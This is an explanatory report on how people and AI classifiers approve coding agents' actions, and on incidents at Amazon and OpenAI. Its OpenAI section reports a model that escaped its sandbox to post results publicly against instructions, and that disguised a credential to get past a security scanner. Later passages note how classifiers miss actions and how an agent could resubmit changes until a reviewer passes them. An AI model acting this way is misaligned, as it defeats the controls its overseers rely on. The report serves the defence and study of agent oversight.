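A developer who lets an agent run every command that begins with "python" without approval has let it run any Python program, including one that deletes files. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had done this.

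The harm an agent can do without approval depends largely on its sandbox, a restricted area that it needs permission to leave. OpenAI says that in one Codex preset, the agent can freely edit files and run commands in its working folder but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. A harmful command inside a sandbox can ruin the project but usually can't damage the rest of the computer.

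The program must also protect its approval settings, since an attacker could otherwise publish a project containing a file that turns approvals off. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that a project's own settings cannot turn on automatic review or the mode that skips approvals.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could not see into or control much.

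### How carefully people approve

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93 percent. Careful reviewers also approve nearly everything when harmful requests are rare, so neither figure proves that people approve without reading.

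More worryingly, 49.5 percent of active command-line users in June 2026 had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were as broad as the Python example. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals switched off. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. They evidently read the plans, though they may reject one because it needs improving rather than because they spot danger.

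Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with about 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic defined a turn as the time from when Claude starts working until it stops.

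Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but most interruptions probably have little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000 that Claude itself classified, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). A watching user also cannot interrupt a command that deletes a folder in under a second. And people who distrust the agent may give up before their 750th session, which would make experienced users look more trusting even if nobody changed their habits.

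Independent surveys also found a lot of careless approval. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewing the code is not a substitute for reviewing actions, because a command can leak a password without leaving any trace in the code.

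Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers review more carefully either. Among those who had heard of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. Heavy users may hear about more problems and also approve more without close review, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

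Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners similar questions in *Let the Agent Do It?*. About 48 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them and 21 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But about 62 percent would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56 percent would never give it full administrative control of the computer. People may find it easier to refuse a whole category of access than to keep judging individual commands throughout the day.

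Some prompts are also impossible to judge. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it approves whatever code the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. (Some reports involved both.)

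Anthropic also measured how often people catch a dangerous request. It had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work with an agent and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of these requests early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

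The testers were not working on their own computers or projects, so they had little to lose, as did the online workers in many studies of automation bias. Developers protecting their own systems may do better. But the drop within sessions is what one would expect if repeated prompts wear people out, and a developer can easily get more than 50 prompts in a working day.

### What one catch costs

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer catches half of the harmful ones, and each prompt takes 10 seconds to review. The reviewer would catch one harmful action per 20,000 prompts, or about every 56 hours of reviewing. Ten seconds is a reasonable guess, since people in Yan's experiment spent about eight seconds on each prompt. The assumed catch rate may be too high. If reviewers caught only 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's testers did, each catch would take about 204 hours.

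The calculation omits the size of the harm. At $100 an hour, 56 hours cost about $5,600, which is very little to spend to save a company's customer records but far too much to save an afternoon's work. Whether approval is worthwhile depends on the average harm prevented. If 99 in 100 harmful actions cost almost nothing and the hundredth costs $1 million, each catch saves $10,000 on average, so requiring approval for every action is still worth the money.

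It also leaves out the option of sorting actions by risk. In an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use, Trębacz and colleagues count 720 actions in 10,000 that needed to leave the sandbox. If these included all the harmful actions and people reviewed nothing else, catching one harmful action would take four hours of review instead of 56. In the autonomy study, Claude classified only 0.8 percent of nearly a million actions as irreversible. Reviewing only that share would cut the time to about 27 minutes per catch if it included all the harmful actions. It would miss some, because an agent may make a harmless-looking request to read a file and later misuse a password.

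Approval prompts can leave an agent idle for an hour while its user is at lunch. But a user who reads them may notice that the agent has misunderstood the task, which is a far more common problem than a harmful command.

### Letting a second model approve

Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions in roughly this way, according to Anthropic:

1. Actions that only read or search files run at once, as do most actions the user has already allowed. The program ignores very broad rules, such as the one for Python.
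2. Edits to files in the project folder also run, because the developer can review and undo them later.
3. A classifier, a separate AI model, judges everything else. It first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reconsiders with more careful reasoning.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

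The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages, so neither the agent's explanations nor instructions an attacker hides on a web page can mislead it into approving an action. Codex's reviewer does see the results of earlier actions and the agent's visible messages, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. This gives it more context, but also more text that could mislead it.

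Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. The quick first check alone missed only 6.6 percent but blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, so Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer needless blocks.

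In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Some of these cases would also be hard for a person to judge, although the user would know what they had meant by the request.

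If one action in 10,000 is harmful, these error rates imply that about 48 harmless actions are blocked for every harmful action blocked. That would be intolerable if each block stopped the work, as it does when a payment is held, but a blocked agent usually tries something else.

Anthropic tested the classifier on the same dangerous commands from its experiment, and it blocked 89.0 percent of them, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5 percent, so adding them as a second check would have raised the total to only 89.6 percent. More attentive reviewers could catch more.

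Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have done different kinds of work in each. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, all 720 attempts to hijack agents with hidden instructions failed in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with approvals switched off, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

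OpenAI reports similar results for Codex. In its illustration, the reviewer denied seven of the 720 actions outside the sandbox and approved the rest. After the denials, the agent found another way in four cases and asked the user in the other three. The reviewer also correctly denied 90.3 percent of artificial examples in which agents overstepped their instructions. Trębacz and colleagues caution that testers still misled it into approving commands.

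Both companies sell the agents they tested, and outside tests can produce much worse results. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites an external test in which Claude Code's auto mode missed as many as 81 percent of the actions it should have blocked, and 36.8 percent of actions never reached the classifier. Miss rates of 11 and 81 percent for the same product suggest that results depend heavily on the choice of test. Anthropic's experiment used clearly dangerous commands, which are presumably the easiest to recognise.

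Anthropic first released auto mode as a research preview for Team customers and recommended using it in isolated environments, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on most plans for individuals and small teams, and a later version extended this to every plan. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

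### Purchases under a signed mandate

An agent that shops while its user is asleep cannot wait for approval of each payment. The user could instead sign, in advance, a mandate that authorises purchases within set limits. For example, it might allow one pair of running shoes in size 42, from any of three named shops, for at most £90, before Friday.

The user's phone adds a digital signature, a code that only the phone can produce and that stops matching if anyone alters the mandate. When the agent finds a pair of shoes for £84, it sends the mandate with the order. The payment company checks the signature, the shop, the date and how much of the £90 remains, then pays. If the shoes cost £95, the company refuses and the agent has to ask the user. The payment company has to enforce the limits because an agent may ignore them if it misunderstands its task or an attacker has hijacked it.

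The mandate caps the loss and leaves a record of what the user agreed to. It does not prevent a bad purchase within the limits, such as the wrong model of shoe. In a dispute over that purchase, the signed mandate might help the shop more than the buyer. The limits also need to cover total spending, since a cap of £90 per purchase would allow 50 purchases at that price. A fraudster who can persuade someone to send a payment can probably also persuade them to sign a mandate.

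People may be reluctant to decide in advance what an agent can do. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. For spending money, 31 of the 35 people in this group chose "ask". However, the rules had no spending limits, so "allow" covered any amount. People might be more willing to approve a specific purchase in advance, such as £90 for shoes.

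Asking those 31 people for approval later did not protect them well. When the agent proposed buying a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested, 19 of them approved it, compared with 11 of the 34 people who had to approve all 18 actions. A mandate listing the purchases the trip required would have blocked the pass.

### Whether fewer prompts make people more careful

Supporters of automatic review argue that people can pay proper attention once the routine prompts are gone. The testers' falling catch rate supports this, and so does the gap between how often Claude Code users reject prompts (3 percent) and plans (39 percent). A plan also gives the user something meaningful to judge, unlike a single obscure command.

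But people do not automatically become more careful when they get fewer prompts. In another of Yan's groups, a model approved eight harmless actions and left people to decide on the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. They blocked 54 percent of the unrequested actions, compared with 60 percent in the group that reviewed every action. The groups were small, so the difference may be due to chance, but the improvement that supporters of fewer prompts would expect did not appear. Wu and colleagues likewise found that developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions with less scrutiny when asked.

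A user who has let an agent run for hours may also have lost track of what it is doing. In OpenAI's illustration, the user gets three questions in 10,000 actions. Each question is more likely to matter than an ordinary prompt, but the user may have to read back through a long session to answer it, and approving without doing so is quicker. Bainbridge's warning about operators who seldom practise also applies.

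Anthropic's experiment compared the classifier with people who faced many prompts, but it did not test how well people judge the few prompts that remain in auto mode. Anthropic could test this by repeating the experiment with the dangerous command hidden in one of those remaining prompts.

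## AI agents acting on company systems: failures and what firms changed

An AI agent with an engineer's permissions can change a company's live systems as well as the files on the engineer's computer. Amazon and OpenAI tightened their controls after incidents involving AI tools, Amazon by adding human reviewers for some systems and OpenAI mainly by monitoring. AI is writing code faster than people can review it, and companies are handing part of the reviewing to AI too.

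### The December interruption at AWS

In December 2025, AWS had an interruption that the Financial Times later linked to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. The newspaper said the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages*. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* cites several reports that the tool had permission to "delete and recreate the environment".

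Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and argued that the same mistake could have caused the problem with any developer tool or with manually typed commands. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. It called the newspaper's claim of a second event at AWS "entirely false".

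Both accounts of the cause can be right. The role made the damage possible for anyone who used it, but an engineer with the same role would probably have hesitated before deleting an entire environment. A company may have given people overly broad permissions for years without harm because they rarely used them fully. That experience is a poor guide to the risk once engineers lend those permissions to an agent.

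Amazon's new safeguards included "mandatory peer review for production access", so a second person must now agree before someone gets access to live systems. This adds human approval for a narrow class of actions, and it should add little work because people request access far less often than they run commands. Amazon did not specify whether the review covers each use or only the first grant. If it covers only the grant, an agent could run thousands of commands under one approval.

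### Two reviewers for 335 retail systems

Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the worst, on 5 March, kept customers from checking out or seeing prices for about six hours. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure, told staff that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that this meant a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before deploying them.

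The Financial Times reported a different rule, under which junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon denied introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools. It said only one of the incidents involved such tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

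The two sides also disagree about how much AI contributed. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. Roytburg reports that the first version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. The deletion could have been a correction or an attempt to avoid embarrassment. Amazon points out that the newspaper later corrected some of its claims.

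Amazon's denial is compatible with the 90-day reset, because the reset covered certain systems regardless of who or what wrote the code. A rule based on which system is changed is also easier to enforce than one based on whether AI was used, because engineers can hide their use of AI more easily than they can hide which system a change affects.

A second reviewer might not have prevented the worst outage. Business Insider reported that the change that caused it had bypassed the normal approval process. If so, people skipped an existing approval, as they did at Swedbank, and requiring two reviews gives them more reason to do so. Software that rejects unreviewed changes would be a better remedy. A second reviewer could have helped in the wiki case, but only if they knew the wiki was out of date.

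Amazon's usual release process, as Liguori described it in 2020, already required one reviewer, so the reset's requirement for a second would roughly double the reviewing on those 335 systems. The company had announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts in the previous six months. Amazon denied that the cuts had contributed to the outages, but they may have made reviewers harder to find.

Treadwell called the measures temporary and said Amazon would also invest in "deterministic and agentic safeguards", meaning fixed rules and checks by AI agents. If the 90 days began with the meeting on 10 March, they ended around 8 June. There seems to be no public report of whether Amazon then dropped the second review, extended it or had the replacements ready. If the rule lapsed without replacements, it was a temporary restoration of the kind the cycle view predicts, but if the replacements were ready,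 the reset was an interim measure until they could take over.

In October, Amazon's senior engineers told their colleagues to learn to use AI "as soon as possible". In the same memo, published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), they also criticised managers' habit of measuring teams by AI use or by the number of code changes and reviews. Counting reviews is especially unwise if the company depends on them for safety, because the quickest way to complete more reviews is to approve changes without reading them. The pressure for speed continues, though. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that one AWS team took an AI model from concept to public release in less than a week.

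### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI paused its employees' access to a model designed to work by itself for very long periods, after problems described in its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions were to post them on the public site GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so, whereas earlier models had given up.

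OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in record-setting entries.

In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. A security scanner blocked the attempt, so the model disguised its login credential to get it past the scanner. It disclosed this purpose to the user and in its reasoning.

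An approval prompt for each action is a weak defence against this behaviour, because each step can look acceptable even if nobody would approve the whole sequence. To judge the fortieth step, a reviewer would need to remember the previous 39 and work out where they were leading.

OpenAI therefore built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. If the monitor detects signs that the model is evading a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and made its actions easier for users to inspect. It then restored limited access.

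A person is asked to make a decision only in the sessions that the monitor flags. That person requested the work and presumably wants it finished, so they are not very independent. A colleague would have less reason to approve it without proper scrutiny, but would need longer to understand what the model had been doing.

OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low in severity. One missed command would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on the machine. It did no harm because it timed out, so the low rating was partly due to luck. The test may also overstate how well the monitor works, since OpenAI built it in response to incidents like these and a new kind of misbehaviour could be harder to detect.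 OpenAI reported no serious evasion in the first several weeks after it restored access.

In August, OpenAI announced further safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It cited its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model might have critical hacking abilities. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* lists the changes as stronger sandboxes, a block on internet access, continuous security testing and wider monitoring that escalates concerns. These are mostly substitutes for human approval, and none requires a person to approve each action.

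### Twice as many changes per reviewer

Adding human review takes more of reviewers' time, which AI has made scarcer. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company gave its engineers a one-year target of using AI to double the number of code changes each of them completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes at the company between January 2024 and April 2026.

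| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a change, in lines | 35 | 61 |
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer commented | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, and the company produced 3.1 times as many changes. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each handled about twice as many changes. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without a comment. Late in the study, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

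The amount of code without human review grew more than the percentages suggest, because the total number of changes also rose. For every 100 changes made before the target, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026 there were 310 changes for every 100 made before, and about 99 of them had no human review, nine times as many. People were also reviewing more, and the number of changes that drew a human comment rose from about 39 to 65, but the amount of code grew faster.

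Open-source projects also leave much AI-assisted work unreviewed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 percent of the accepted changes that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations involved in AI. Over time, human reviewers made fewer comments per thousand lines, both on changes written with AI and on those written without it. Reviewers may have paid less attention, but the rate would also fall if changes grew longer and each received the same number of comments.

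A few heavy users may account for much of the missing review. AI-assisted changes in that study typically had a review rate about eight percentage points lower than other changes, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. The rate was much lower for "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once. It fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent, or to 40 percent in projects that were active throughout.

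Human review has weakened mostly because people look at a smaller share of changes. When they do review AI-written code, they seem to take it seriously. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that, in open-source projects, changes from four of five agents attracted more comments on average than changes written by people. Changes from all five were accepted faster, which may reflect simpler tasks. At the company with the doubling target, AI-written changes drew about 9 percent more comments than other changes of similar size by the same author, and took about 20 percent longer from first human review to acceptance.

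This checking uses up some of the time AI saves. Baolin and Harvey, in *Balancing AI tensions*, an analysis for DORA, found that when developers save time writing code, they often spend it auditing and verifying the code. Teams in a JetBrains survey also said the volume of AI-generated changes slowed their reviews, according to Help Net Security's *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (2026).

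### Whether releases became less stable

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality when human review declined. The share of changes that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. After completing an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to start a bug fix in the same project than a new feature.

However, reverts are an imprecise measure of how less human review affects quality. Suppose 2 percent of unreviewed changes contain a serious fault and human review halves this to 1 percent. If the share of changes with human review drops from 89 to 68 percent, the overall fault rate rises from 1.11 to 1.32 percent, an increase of about a fifth. The company could easily miss such a rise in its revert figures, especially if AI reviewers caught some of the extra faults.

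Somebody also has to notice a fault before reverting the change that caused it, and fewer people were now reading the code. He and his colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss incidents, undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. They estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all changes grew 1.8-fold, but they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

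DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that AI use was associated with faster delivery, reversing the previous year's result, but still with less stable delivery. DORA suggests that teams have sped up without adapting the systems that keep fast changes safe. It estimates that, of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses AI more will report more instability (quoted in RedMonk, 2025). Like DORA's earlier findings on approval boards, this is a correlation in self-reported data.

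These were still DORA's latest annual results in September 2026, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-generierter Code verschiebt den Aufwand vom Schreiben zum Prüfen*, though DORA published a report on the financial return from AI that May. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) summarises that report's main message as a warning that AI magnifies an organisation's existing problems, including weak reviews.

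Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, analyzed two years of data on about 22,000 developers. The chance of an incident per accepted change more than tripled, and changes accepted without any review rose by 31.3 percent, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Is Accelerating Software Development*.

Missing reviews cannot explain most of that increase. Even if unreviewed changes caused every incident, 31.3 percent more of them, each as risky as before, would raise incidents per change by at most 31.3 percent. The rest must have other causes, such as larger changes, worse code or reviewers who approve without reading. Making sure every change has a reviewer would therefore probably not be enough to undo most of the increase.

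He et al. counted reverts, while Faros AI counted incidents. Both findings could be right, because a team can repair an incident with a new change instead of reverting the old one. An independent study that tracked both measures at the same companies would help settle the question.

### AI reviewing AI-written code

Companies are already relying on AI reviewers, though He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate how well these reviewers work. A model that reviews its own code may miss its mistakes.

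Using a reviewer model from another company might reduce this problem, but both models can still rely on the same false information. At Amazon, an AI tool took bad advice from an outdated wiki. A model from any company, or a person who trusted the wiki, would have found that the advice matched the page. Checking the advice against the live system's settings would have been more independent than getting another opinion based on the same page.

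A firm can measure this overlap by planting faults. Suppose it plants 200 faults in AI-written code and asks both the AI author and an AI reviewer to find them. Each misses 60, or 30 percent. If their misses were independent, they would have about 18 in common (200 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they have 45 in common, the earlier formula for two checkers implies that about 73 percent of each one's misses have a common cause. The firm could then try a different model, or give the reviewer different information, to see whether the overlap shrinks. The planted faults should resemble mistakes that AI makes, since a model may easily spot artificial ones.

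An agent may also get a bad change past a reviewer by resubmitting it with small alterations. If the reviewer wrongly passes the change 10 percent of the time, and the results are independent, the chance that it gets through within ten attempts is about 65 percent (1 − 0.9^10). This is a realistic worry because OpenAI's long-running model kept searching for ways around obstacles. Firms can limit the number of attempts and send the change to a person after a few refusals.

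AWS engineer Marc Brooker favours a different approach in SE Radio's *Marc Brooker on Spec-Driven AI Dev* (2026). Developers write a specification of what the software should do and use it to guide both the code and the automated tests. In property-based testing, for example, a developer can state that a refund must never exceed the original payment, and a program then tries many combinations of payments and refunds, looking for one that breaks the rule. This lets the team check the code's behaviour without reading every line.

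Tests are an independent check if a person has thought about the specification. A person can review a one-page specification more carefully than 5,000 lines of code, and may reuse it for many later changes. But if an AI writes the specification, the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can affect all three.

If software automatically approves whatever an AI reviewer passes, a dishonest developer no longer needs an accomplice to get fraudulent code approved. Counting reverts and incidents would not reveal a successful fraud, because the fraud may cause no outage and give nobody a reason to undo the change. A company that lets AI approve most of its code can still require a second person to approve changes to payments, access rights and the AI reviewer's own settings.
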